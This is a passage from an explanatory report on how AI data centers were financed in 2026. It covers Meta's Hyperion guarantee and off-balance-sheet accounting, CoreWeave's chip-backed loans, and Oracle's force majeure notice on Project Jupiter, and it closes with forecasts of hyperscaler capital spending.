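Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the shortfall if Meta leaves the campus when it is worth less than an agreed amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed value is $24 billion and the campus would sell for $15 billion. Meta would owe the venture $9 billion, on top of the $12.3 billion of rent it had already paid. If the campus were worth $25 billion, Meta would owe nothing more.

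The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If each renewal lasts four years, this period should include every date on which Meta could decline to renew. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

Bondholders still face a few risks. The guarantee pays only if certain conditions are met, construction could run late, and Meta itself could fail. But Meta has taken on most of the risk that nobody else will want the campus.

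Meta used nearly the same terms for its El Paso data center in July 2026. It again signed a four-year lease that it can extend to 20 years, and guaranteed a value of about $13 billion against $12.5 billion of debt. In both deals, the guaranteed value starts about 4% above the debt.

### Why Meta leaves the debt off its balance sheet

US accounting rules require a company to count an SPV's debt as its own if it has the power to make the decisions that most affect the SPV's results and could gain or lose a significant amount from those results. Meta could clearly lose a lot on Hyperion, so it must count the SPV's debt if it also has that power.

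Meta concluded that the most important decisions are about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants or selling buildings, and that it doesn't control those decisions. It therefore reports its 20% share as an investment, worth $2.37 billion in March 2026, and doesn't count the $27 billion of bonds as its own debt.

One can reasonably dispute this conclusion, because Meta manages the construction and the property and will rent the whole campus. The venture needs another tenant only if Meta leaves, so Meta's decision about renewing could matter more than anything Blue Owl's funds decide. The reply is that a tenant who can leave doesn't control the property, since somebody else would choose the next tenant and the price.

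The rent is also not yet on Meta's balance sheet. A company records a lease as a liability when the lease begins, and counts only the years it is reasonably certain to stay. Meta has nothing to record until 2029, and may then record only the first four years. If it stayed for all 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $61.6 billion.

Meta also has not recorded a liability for the guarantee, because it considers a payment improbable, even though it might have to pay if it leaves. Meta can hold this view without being "reasonably certain" that it will stay, since that is a high standard that a company with a 70% chance of staying might not meet. Meta may also expect the campus to keep its value.

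Meta's auditor singled out the judgment about control as a "critical audit matter", according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The label means the issue was especially hard to judge, not that the auditor disagreed with Meta.

Small differences in a lease contract can determine whether a company has to report the financing as debt. SpaceX leases AI chips from Valor Equity Partners in what was meant to be a sale-leaseback, in which a company sells an asset and immediately rents it back (Sean 2026, *Sale-Leaseback, Explained*). But the leases gave SpaceX so many of the benefits of ownership that the deal did not count as a sale under accounting rules, so SpaceX reports $12.9 billion of debt.

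Some critics compare Hyperion with Enron, an energy company that used partnerships to hide debts and losses before it went bankrupt in 2001. Enron's finance chief ran some of those partnerships, and Enron supported them with its own shares, so the support failed when the share price fell. Meta's partner, by contrast, is an outside investment firm, and Meta publishes the most it could lose on Hyperion, which was $45.99 billion in March. Standard-setters tightened the rules on such entities after Enron, and Meta is applying those rules.

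This financing is also often compared to the 2008 financial crisis. In The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), Sa-Pyung Sean Shin argues that companies have forgotten the crisis's lesson about moving risks off their balance sheets. Before the crisis, banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles bought long-term assets with loans they had to renew every few weeks or months, and they collapsed when lenders stopped renewing them. Hyperion's SPV can't fail in that way because its bonds run for about 24 years, roughly until Meta's last possible lease would end.

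The critics are right that Meta still bears most of the risk, and the accounting makes the company look less indebted than it is. Adding the full $45.99 billion to the $58.75 billion of long-term debt Meta had in March would raise the total by 78%, to about $105 billion. Meta could still afford that debt, which would be less than one year of its operating cash flow.

### Construction loans and securitization

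A developer who wants to build a data center usually signs up a tenant before borrowing. Banks then lend most of the construction cost in stages, expecting the tenant's rent to repay the loans. If a $1 billion data center is built with $800 million of loans and $200 million of the developer's money, the developer bears the first $200 million of any losses if the project fails.

The lease also determines who pays if construction costs more than planned. CoreWeave's quarterly report for January to March (CoreWeave, 2026) describes a 16-year lease on a 525-megawatt site, with total rent between $18.7 billion and $19.6 billion depending on what the landlord spends on construction. CoreWeave therefore bears any overrun until the total rent reaches $19.6 billion.

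The risk of delay is harder to pass on to a tenant, because tenants generally don't pay for a building they can't use. For example, Oracle has given notice that it reserves the right to defer payments on a New Mexico data center campus if the campus isn't ready in 2028. A developer owned by Blue Owl is building it. After the notice, banks and investors were quoting the $18 billion of loans tied to the campus at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed by Cape Fear Advisors. At 90 cents, the lenders had a paper loss of $1.8 billion, though no one had missed a payment. Oracle said such notices "do not, by themselves, establish a project delay."

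Once a data center is finished and the tenant is paying rent, the developer can replace the construction loan with cheaper long-term debt. Securitization is one way to do this. The developer transfers several finished data centers to an SPV, which sells bonds and repays them from the combined rents. The SPV splits the bonds into senior ones, which it repays first, and junior ones, which pay a higher yield.

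Suppose an SPV owns $1 billion of data centers and has sold $600 million of senior bonds and $150 million of junior bonds. If the tenants leave and the buildings sell for $700 million, the senior investors get all their money back. The junior investors get back $100 million of their $150 million, and the owners lose their whole $250 million. Combining many buildings protects investors when one tenant fails, but protects them much less if demand for AI falls everywhere.

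### A loan secured on chips

Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so lenders want their money back within a few years. One example is CoreWeave's $2.6 billion delayed-draw term loan of August 2026, which the company calls DDTL 5.5. This type of loan lets the company borrow in stages as it buys equipment.

The borrower is a CoreWeave subsidiary that holds the chips and the customer contracts. Each time it draws money, it can borrow up to 70% of what it is spending on equipment, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). CoreWeave has to provide the rest. The lenders can seize the chips if the borrower defaults.

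The loan's interest rate is 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars. The borrower repays principal monthly from February 2027, on a schedule fixed at signing, and must finish by September 1, 2031. CoreWeave's public filings omit the percentage due each month. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that CoreWeave also pays a fee of 0.5% a year on money it hasn't yet drawn.

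Customers' payments go first toward repaying the loan, and CoreWeave, the parent company, gets what is left. If the company breaches a contract badly enough for the customer to cancel, the lenders can stop any of the remaining cash from reaching CoreWeave.

The customers include AI, financial and technology companies, and their contracts last about three years on average, while the loan lasts about five. CoreWeave (2026) presents the difference as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for chips, because its earlier loans of this kind relied on contracts that lasted as long as the debt. But the lenders also charged more for this loan. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, highlights the two-year gap, during which the borrower will have to renew contracts or find new customers.

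The next table compares the August loan with two earlier ones, using CoreWeave's announcements and its regulatory filings from March (*Form 8-K*, 2026) and May (*Form 8-K*, 2026).

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loan | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Interest above SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.50 points | 5.50 points |
| Final repayment | March 2032 | November 2031 | September 2031 |
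| CoreWeave's guarantee | only for specified "bad acts" | full | full |
| Cash needed per $1 of interest and principal due | $1.15 | $1.35 | $1.35 |

The March loan is the cheapest, even though CoreWeave barely guarantees it and it finances up to 90% of the cost of the equipment. Contracts worth at least $19 billion with Meta, the customer, support the loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The lenders evidently charged less because they put far more value on Meta's promise to pay than on CoreWeave's guarantee.

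Borrowing of this kind became more expensive during the year. In December, CoreWeave borrowed another $4.35 billion for six years against chips and a Meta contract, at 3 percentage points above the benchmark, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). That was 0.75 percentage points more than in March.

The December loan was still popular. Orders passed $8 billion so quickly that CoreWeave made the deadline five hours earlier, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Orders ended above $10 billion. The loan is rated investment grade, although CoreWeave itself is rated junk.

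A Meta contract protects CoreWeave's lenders less than a Meta bond would, because Meta pays only for computing power it receives and can reclaim money it paid in advance if certain delays last too long. The lenders therefore depend on CoreWeave to keep the machines running as well as on Meta to pay. SpaceX, by contrast, reportedly has to pay the rent on one set of leased chips even if the equipment fails.

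The chip loans also make up a minority of CoreWeave's recent borrowing. Its debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors find that only about $8 billion of this was in the project subsidiaries. The parent company took on the rest, much of it unsecured or owed to equipment suppliers. The parent's creditors are paid from what is left after the chip lenders are paid. In late November, CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9%, while the Meta-backed loan was expected to yield 7% to 7.5%.

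### When the chips are worth less than the loan

Suppose a lender lends $80 against chips that cost $100, and the chips lose 35% of their resale value each year. The table compares the chips' value with the amount still owed on each of three loans, all repaid in equal yearly installments.

| End of year | Resale value of chips | Owed on $80, repaid over 5 years | Owed on $80, repaid over 4 years | Owed on $70, repaid over 5 years |
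|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $65 | $64 | $60 | $56 |
| 2 | $42 | $48 | $40 | $42 |
| 3 | $27 | $32 | $20 | $28 |
| 4 | $18 | $16 | $0 | $14 |

After two years the chips would sell for about $42. A lender with a five-year loan would still be owed $48 and would lose about $6 in a forced sale, before legal costs, while a lender with a four-year loan would be owed $40 and would recover all of it. Lending $70 instead of $80 over five years protects the lender nearly as well as the four-year schedule. The chips would then be worth almost exactly what is owed after two years, and less than $1 below it after three.

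A low resale value matters only if the borrower stops paying. As long as customers pay for the chips under contract, their payments repay the lender. A loan like CoreWeave's August loan is therefore riskiest at the end of the third year, when the average customer contract will have expired. If the loan covered 70% of the chips' price and was repaid in equal installments, the borrower would still owe $28 for every $100 originally spent on chips, and those chips would be worth $27. CoreWeave's actual repayment schedule may be faster or slower.

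Some of CoreWeave's older loans address this problem by requiring larger payments when the contracts are due to end before the loan does. CoreWeave repaid $1.06 billion on the three oldest between July and September 2026, so this design has worked while demand for chips has been strong.

The result depends heavily on how fast the chips lose value. The five-year, $80 loan stays fully covered if the chips lose just under 31% of their value a year or less, but not if they lose 35%. Companies' accounts are little help in estimating what the chips would sell for, because a company that writes off its chips evenly over six years would list them at $67 after two years, whatever a buyer would pay.

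### What chips earned in 2026

Rental prices are the best public evidence of what used AI chips are worth, since few large sales have published prices. Demand for computing power was very strong in 2026. In August, Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* that CoreWeave's revenue had more than doubled and that customers had signed up for $104 billion of future work. As long as computing power is scarce, owners can find users even for older chips.

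By November, CoreWeave was charging more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short contracts, and $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. (The building is a small part of this. Rent on the 525-megawatt site works out at a little over $2 million per megawatt a year.)

The gap between short and long contracts suggests that customers and CoreWeave both expect prices to fall. A price that started at $40 million would have to fall by about 29% a year to average $22.5 million over five years. That is only slightly below the 31% at which the $80 loan gets into trouble.

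This estimate is rough. CoreWeave discounts long contracts partly because they guarantee it business, so it probably expects a slower fall than 29%. But a chip's resale value can fall faster than its rental price, because an older chip has fewer years of work left. High rents in 2026 help lenders whose loans are nearly repaid, but they are weak evidence of what chips bought this year will earn in 2029.

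### Guarantees from a stronger company

A lender may hesitate to finance a building for a young company that might not exist in 15 years. A richer company can solve this by promising to pay the rent if the tenant doesn't. Google has done this for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by guaranteeing its leases in Kentucky. The developer's lenders can then rely on Google's credit as well as Anthropic's.

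Suppose a developer borrows $5 billion for a data center. Lenders would charge 9% if they relied on the tenant alone, but 6% with a guarantee. The guarantee saves $150 million a year in interest, which the developer and tenant can share through a lower rent. The guarantor pays nothing at first and loses money only if the tenant defaults and nobody else will pay as much for the space.

A guarantor's maximum loss can be far larger than its expected loss. If $10 billion of rent remained, with a 10% chance that the tenant would default and be replaced by one paying half as much, the guarantor's expected loss would be $500 million, but its loss after a default would be $5 billion. Guarantees like this don't appear as ordinary borrowing, so an investor who looks only at the guarantor's bonds will miss them.

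Google also owns part of Anthropic, so if Anthropic got into trouble, Google could have to pay the rent while its shares in Anthropic lost value.

### Rent promised on buildings that aren't ready

Leases that haven't started are among the largest commitments not recorded on Meta's balance sheet. They came to $182.88 billion at the end of March 2026 and $278.99 billion at the end of June, according to BTW Media. In July, Meta signed about $68 billion more for data centers it expects to start using in 2027 and 2028. That brings the total to about $347 billion, roughly four times the value of the bonds Meta had outstanding after its April sale.

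Meta's leases and the $443.5 billion that Microsoft had promised totaled about $722 billion at the end of June. CoreWeave is much smaller, but it too has promised far more rent than it has borrowed. In March, it had $40.7 billion of leases that hadn't begun, plus the lease on the 525-megawatt site, for a total of about $60 billion, compared with $25 billion of total debt.

These totals overstate the burden in today's money, because the companies will pay the rent over many years. At an interest rate of 6%, a promise to pay $1 billion a year for 20 years is worth about $11.5 billion today, not $20 billion. For the same reason, CoreWeave reports a liability of $10 billion on operating leases that have already begun, although it owes $17 billion of rent on them.

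Meta owes little on these leases until the buildings are ready, but it can't cancel most of them just because AI earns less than Meta hoped. It can end some early, as at Hyperion, but may have to pay to do so. The totals generally exclude optional renewals, so a company can end up paying much more than it has promised if its plans succeed.

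## The view that linked loans, insurance and payments could fail together

A data center's lease, loans and guarantees can each look sound and still fail together, because each depends on the others. Liz Hoffman, the business and finance editor of the news site Semafor, warned about this on September 24, 2026, in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026). She compared AI financing to Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower until it falls. The blocks are "loans, insurance policies, and milestone-triggered payments", and lenders and insurers can lose money if one slips.

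A lender can lose money even if every company involved has plenty of cash, because a contract may excuse the tenant from paying if a building is finished late. Investors who can't trace all such conditions may ask for extra yield to cover the ones they have missed.

### How one delay spreads

Suppose a developer is building a $5 billion data center with $4 billion of bank loans and $1 billion of its own money. A tenant has agreed to pay $500 million a year in rent from January 2028, and the banks have lent $2.5 billion so far. The state then refuses a permit for the power plant, which delays the opening by a year.

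1. The developer doesn't receive the $500 million of rent it expected in 2028.
2. Interest keeps adding up. At 7%, it comes to $175 million a year on the money already borrowed.
3. The missed milestone may allow the banks to hold back the other $1.5 billion.
4. Without that money, the developer can't pay its contractors, and the delay gets longer.
5. If the delay passes a deadline in the lease, the tenant can leave. The banks then have a claim on an unfinished building with no tenant, and they turn to any guarantor or insurer.

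The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in its March 2026 memo *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom* that loans, leases and guarantees all depend on builders finishing by set dates. Builders can easily miss those dates, because equipment can take eight to 24 months to arrive and a connection to the power grid can take five years.

A guarantee may not protect bondholders if a data center is finished late. In October 2025, TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, sold $3.2 billion of junk bonds to build a data center in New York State for Fluidstack, which rents out AI chips. Google promised to step in if Fluidstack couldn't pay its rent, and in return got the right to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf. But the promise takes effect only once the building is finished and the lease has started. If construction runs more than 180 days late, Fluidstack can cancel, and Google would owe nothing. TeraWulf would still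 owe its bondholders 7.75% interest, or $248 million a year.

A default on one loan can also spread to others through cross-default clauses, which let a lender demand repayment when the borrower defaults on a different debt. If a company has four loans of $2 billion each and misses a payment on one, the other three lenders can demand $6 billion at once. Quinn Emanuel thinks a default on one of CoreWeave's loans could spread to the rest and leave the company unable to pay rent, which would hurt investors who own bonds backed by that rent.

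The memo became widely read only months later. Hoffman (2026), in *Quinn Emanuel issues warning over data-center financing*, described it in October as Wall Street's required reading that week. The memo sets out worst cases, which Quinn Emanuel has a reason to emphasize because it earns fees from the kind of lawsuits it predicts. The firm labels the memo as attorney advertising.

Lenders also have good reasons to stop the chain early. A finished data center with a tenant is worth far more than an unfinished one, so banks will often extend a deadline or accept a fee rather than stop lending. According to a shareholder lawsuit that Quinn Emanuel describes, bad weather caused a delay of several months at a data center in Denton, Texas, that CoreWeave needed for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast in November 2025 and its shareholders sued, but lenders gave it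 billions of dollars in new loans in 2026.

Lenders are less able to wait when they finance a project before everything it needs is in place. John Greenwood of Goldman Sachs told The Information, a technology news site, that developers were asking for many short-term loans to cover early work before they had signed contracts and leases. The Information also reports that many developers now put each project in its own subsidiary, which has no track record and may limit what lenders can recover.

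### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a data center campus under construction in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, is the clearest test of Hoffman's warning so far. It belongs to Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centers across the United States. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, a database entry by the research group Epoch AI, projects that the campus will have the computing power of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028.

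| Party | What it provides | What it is counting on |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 banks | $18 billion of loans | rent from Oracle, then new lenders to replace them |
| Blue Owl | equity, through the developer it owns | what is left of the rent after the banks are paid |
| Yucca Growth Infrastructure | the power plant | an air quality permit from the state |
| Oracle | the chips, and rent for the campus | payments from OpenAI |
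| OpenAI | payments for computing power | its customers and investors |

The banks made the four-year loans in November 2025 at about 2.5 percentage points above Treasuries, according to Quinn Emanuel. The developer will therefore need new lenders by about November 2029, and they will want to see rent coming in. If the campus opened in July 2028, the developer would have 16 months of rent to show them, but a one-year delay would leave only four. In December 2025, Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* also raised the concern that credit could be scarce by the time today's construction loans need replacing.

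The $18 billion in loans also covers only about 11% of the project's expected cost, which Zepeda (2026) puts at nearly $165 billion in *Oracle releases new energy-specific proposals for "Project Jupiter" in Santa Teresa*. The rest, including the money Oracle will need for chips, still has to come from elsewhere.

### The missing power

The developers plan to run the campus on its own power plant, a microgrid of Bloom Energy fuel cells. They can't build it without an air quality permit from the New Mexico Environment Department, which had not approved the project when Zepeda wrote in early July.

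Peck reports that the state land commissioner rejected part of the plan over the summer, which forced delays. On August 19, the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 reported in a headline that a gas pipeline to an important Stargate data center, most likely this one, had been refused twice and that the company was looking for another route.

That month, the New Mexico Supreme Court temporarily halted work on the air permit and suspended an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction, according to *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization* (Willis, 2026). Yucca asked the court to let the permit process continue in the meantime so it could keep filing documents and meet its deadlines. *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers* (Salas, 2026) reported on September 1 that the judges unanimously refused.

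On September 17, the court lifted its order, again unanimously, and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). When news of Oracle's notice to the developer came a week later, the legal obstacle was gone, but the project still had no permit.

In mid-October, Oracle and Yucca proposed a cleaner design for the power plant. Oracle's press release *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases* describes the change as a response to questions from the state and comments from the public. Gentin (2026) reports in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that construction still hadn't started on October 19. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reports that the permit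 timeline looked unrealistic by the end of the month, but neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would officially rule on it.

The latest known step came in early November, when the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the public hearing on the permit. Gentin (2026) reports in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the developers had never before asked for more time on the permit, and that the buildings they had already put up still had no power.

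### What the price of the loans implies

Shortly before Oracle's notice became public, 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* reported that the project's loans were priced at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, so news of the notice can't have pushed them down to that level. The banks' effort to sell the loans to other investors had already stalled.

A discount of 10 cents on the dollar is large for a loan with about three years left. If the interest rate is about 7.25%, a buyer who pays 90 cents on the dollar and is repaid in full and on time earns about 11.25% a year. That is roughly 6.5 percentage points more than Treasuries, compared with 2.5 when the banks made the loan. It is also more than the 5.5 points above SOFR that CoreWeave, a junk-rated company, agreed to pay on its August chip loan.

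If a default would cost lenders 40 cents on the dollar, they would want a 10-cent discount to cover an extra one-in-four chance of default. The true extra chance is probably lower, because part of the discount has other causes. 高 links the discount to growing concern about Oracle's borrowing and credit. Quinn Emanuel notes that JPMorgan was struggling to find investors for Stargate loans in January, months before the summer's refusals. The low price therefore supports the views that lenders own too much Oracle debt or doubt Oracle itself as much as it supports Hoffman's view.

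### What Oracle's notice does

Force majeure is a legal term for events outside a company's control, such as wars, storms and some government decisions, that excuse it from meeting an obligation on time. Contracts usually list the events that count and require prompt notice. A company that waits too long can lose the right to be excused, so it may send a notice before anyone knows whether there will be a delay.

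Oracle's notice only reserves the right to pay later, and doesn't cancel the lease or the rent. The developer could still dispute whether New Mexico's decisions count as force majeure, for example by arguing that Oracle should have expected trouble with a project that local people had been fighting since at least 2025. Quinn Emanuel expects many similar disputes over whether late power connections or labor shortages were unforeseeable.

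Oracle said that Project Jupiter remained on schedule, that the force majeure notice was not an exit and that the two sides were still aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. But analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought Oracle must now see enough risk in the project to want legal protection.

Both could have been right in September, because a company can expect to open a data center on time and still protect itself against a delay. Oracle's statement became harder to accept in November, when the developers asked to delay the hearing on a power plant they hadn't begun to build. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) had linked the notice to energy delays from the start.

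The notice also suggests that Oracle may have agreed to start paying on a fixed date in 2028, even if the finished buildings had no electricity. A tenant that owed nothing until a building was usable would not need to reserve a right to pay later. One possible reason is that Oracle is working with Yucca on the power plant and accepted some of the risk that it would be late. If so, the banks had been counting on Oracle to cover that risk, and a successful force majeure claim would return it to the developer and the banks.

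### Insurers that don't want the whole risk

Lenders normally require insurance on a data center, because a fire or tornado could destroy the building whose rent repays the loan. McDonnell (2026), in *Data centers have an insurance problem*, describes skeptical insurers as the latest problem for developers, after hardware shortages, angry neighbors and slow permits.

Insurers' main difficulty is that so much insured value is in one place. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 buildings worth $20 million each, and each has a 0.1% chance of burning down in a year. It can expect to lose about one building a year, or $20 million, and even a year with 10 fires would cost it $200 million. If it instead covers a single $20 billion campus with the same 0.1% chance of burning down, its average yearly loss is still $20 million, but one fire would cost it $20 billion.

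The news-summary service AllMind reports that single campuses worth $10 billion to $20 billion or more are straining insurers. The insurance broker Marsh has responded by expanding Nimbus, which insures data centers during construction, from €1 billion to $2.7 billion. That would cover at most about a quarter of a $10 billion campus, and about 5% of Meta's Hyperion campus at its planned cost of more than $50 billion. Developers can combine several insurers, but each added insurer's terms must also match the loan's.

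Insurance would probably help little at Project Jupiter. Standard cover for a late opening pays when physical damage, such as a fire or flood, causes the delay, so it usually wouldn't cover a refused permit. An insurer that has promised to repay a lender after a default is much more exposed, because it may have to pay whatever the cause. Hoffman's warning about insurers therefore applies more to this kind of credit insurance than to cover for buildings.

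### OpenAI as a tenant

Oracle is the tenant at Project Jupiter, but OpenAI will use the chips, and Oracle needs OpenAI's money to make the project pay.

OpenAI has promised to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, according to Quinn Emanuel. That adds up to $360 billion over several years, or 10 times the revenue OpenAI expected in 2026.

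高, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI forecast in an internal July presentation that its free cash flow would total -$278 billion from 2026 to 2030. To cover that, it would have to raise an average of almost $56 billion a year. The forecast assumes that revenue grows from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. If revenue were 20% below that steady growth path from 2027 through 2030, OpenAI would need about $145 billion more unless it cut spending.

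Oracle owes its rent whether or not OpenAI pays. If OpenAI fell behind on its payments, Oracle would have to find other customers, which looked possible in 2026. Another 华尔街见闻 headline from September reported that Oracle's customers were paying 20% more to renew contracts for AI chips. But few customers could take over a site with the power of 5.1 million H100 chips, and demand would probably be weaker if OpenAI were in trouble.

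### When the guarantor depends on the tenant

OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, so it has relied on a supplier's credit. *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Nvidia, whose chief executive is Jensen Huang, guaranteed $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease space in the largest data center ever built. Broadcom, another chip company, had given Anthropic similar support a few weeks earlier, which Hoffman compared to "getting your parents to cosign the lease on your first apartment".

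Nvidia's income depends partly on OpenAI, because Nvidia earns much of its money by selling chips to companies that serve OpenAI. This is part of what critics call circular financing. Nvidia has committed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, and Oracle spends some of that money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also owns about 7% of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI.

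Quinn Emanuel compares this to the late 1990s, when the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lent telecom companies money to buy equipment from them. Sales looked strong until the customers defaulted, and Nortel later went bankrupt.

The danger for a lender is that the guarantor may be weakest when the tenant stops paying. Suppose the tenant has a 20% chance of default and the guarantor has a 2% chance. If the two risks are unrelated, both companies default 0.4% of the time (20% × 2%). If the guarantor's chance of default rises to 8% when the tenant defaults, both default 1.6% of the time, four times as often, even though each company's overall chance of default is unchanged.

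The comparison with Nortel has limits. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI buys shares, so OpenAI never has to repay it as Nortel's customers had to repay their loans. Most of OpenAI's expected $36 billion of revenue in 2026 also has to come from people and businesses that use its products, because the total is far too large for Nvidia's money to explain. The circular financing would become dangerous if that outside revenue fell well short of what OpenAI has promised to spend.

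### Who gains from a delay clause

Some bond investors see Oracle's notice as mildly good news. If a hyperscaler can put off rent on a building that is behind schedule, it has more cash to pay its own bondholders. Johnathan Owen, who manages portfolios at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company wouldn't want to be "making lease payments on a project that doesn't currently exist".

A clause that lets a tenant delay rent should make the tenant's corporate bonds safer and the project's debt riskier. If Oracle put off $1 billion of rent for a year, it would have $1 billion more in cash, and the developer would have $1 billion less to pay its lenders. This fits the yields in the summer of 2026, when the vehicle behind Meta's El Paso data center paid more than twice the spread that Alphabet paid on its own 40-year bonds. Hoffman's warning therefore explains the high cost of project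 debt better than it explains the 37-point premium on the companies' own bonds.

Investors did not treat the notice as the start of a collapse. On September 24, spreads on bonds for other data centers that Oracle had agreed to rent widened sharply in the morning, then narrowed somewhat by the end of the day.

Oracle's own lenders weren't reassured, though, and the cost of insuring its debt rose that day. One reason may be that a delay clause covers rent but not the value that chips lose while they sit idle. If Oracle had already bought $10 billion of chips for the campus, and they lost 35% of their value each year, a six-month delay would cost it about $1.9 billion unless it could use them elsewhere. Oracle would also wait longer for OpenAI's payments.

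## How much the companies will spend and borrow in 2026 and 2027

If investors demand the premium because they own too many AI bonds, it should fade when the companies start selling fewer. If they demand it because the companies have become weaker borrowers, it should last until the companies' new data centers bring in enough cash. In both cases, how long the premium lasts depends on how much the companies spend in 2027 and how much of that they borrow.

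### From spending to borrowing

Every forecast of a company's borrowing rests on the same sum:

New borrowing = capex + dividends + share buybacks + maturing debt − operating cash flow − cash drawn down

Suppose a company spends $200 billion on data centers, pays $15 billion to shareholders and repays $5 billion of old bonds. If its operations bring in $170 billion and it uses $10 billion of its savings, it has to borrow $40 billion. It has to borrow more if it also buys stakes in other companies. It can borrow less by selling new shares, as Alphabet did in June 2026 when it raised $84.75 billion, according to FactSet (2026).

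Meta, for example, expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 and had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months of the year. Its operations brought in $32.8 billion in the third quarter, according to 杨. If they bring in the same amount in the fourth quarter, Meta will be $16 billion to $26 billion short. In early November it raised roughly $25 billion by selling bonds in dollars and euros.

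### What the companies have said

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares the guidance that four of the companies gave for 2026 at three points in the year.

| Guidance as of | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | at least $140 billion (estimate) | at least $640 billion |
| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
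| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so its figure may cover a different 12 months from the others. Microsoft lowered its guidance in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The delay probably moves spending into 2027 rather than cancelling it.

Oracle, the fifth company, spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, which would bring the total for all five to between $775 billion and $795 billion. Its spending has since sped up, reaching $28.5 billion in the quarter to August. The commonly reported figure of "more than $750 billion" for the five, which 高 also gives, is therefore correct but a little low.

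None of the four companies in the table gave a number for 2027 in October. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them, unless the industry deliberately slows the development of AI.

Alphabet would find it hard to cut its spending. At the end of September it had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capex for 2026. It had another $152 billion of obligations, including leases on buildings it hadn't yet started to use. Some of the purchases are energy, or parts for chips that Alphabet will sell to other companies, so not all of the $924 billion will become capex.

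### Why analysts' forecasts differ

Forecasts for 2027 capex range from $870 billion to more than $1.3 trillion. The lowest is an average of analysts' estimates that PIMCO published earlier in 2026. The highest comes from S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), which adds SpaceX to the usual five companies.

Other estimates fall in between. Zawya's *Global AI debt issuance to top 500bln in 2026* (2026) gives Morgan Stanley's estimate, which leaves out Oracle. 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026) gives Goldman Sachs' forecast, and Chief Investment Officer's *How AI-Related Debt is Changing the Bond Market* gives the average of the estimates Bloomberg collects. *Goldman skjult 18 billion USD stor off balance sheet tidsbombe*, from the Danish newsletter Ugebrev.dk, quotes a Goldman report that gives an earlier average.

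| Forecast | Date | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' average (PIMCO) | earlier in 2026 | five | nearly $690 billion | $870 billion |
| Analysts' average (Goldman) | June | hyperscalers | about $754 billion | $920 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | June | four | $700 billion | over $1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | July | five | $750 billion | nearly $1.2 trillion |
| Analysts' average (Bloomberg) | July 31 | five | $777 billion | $1.08 trillion |
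| S&P Global Ratings | August | six | not given | over $1.3 trillion |

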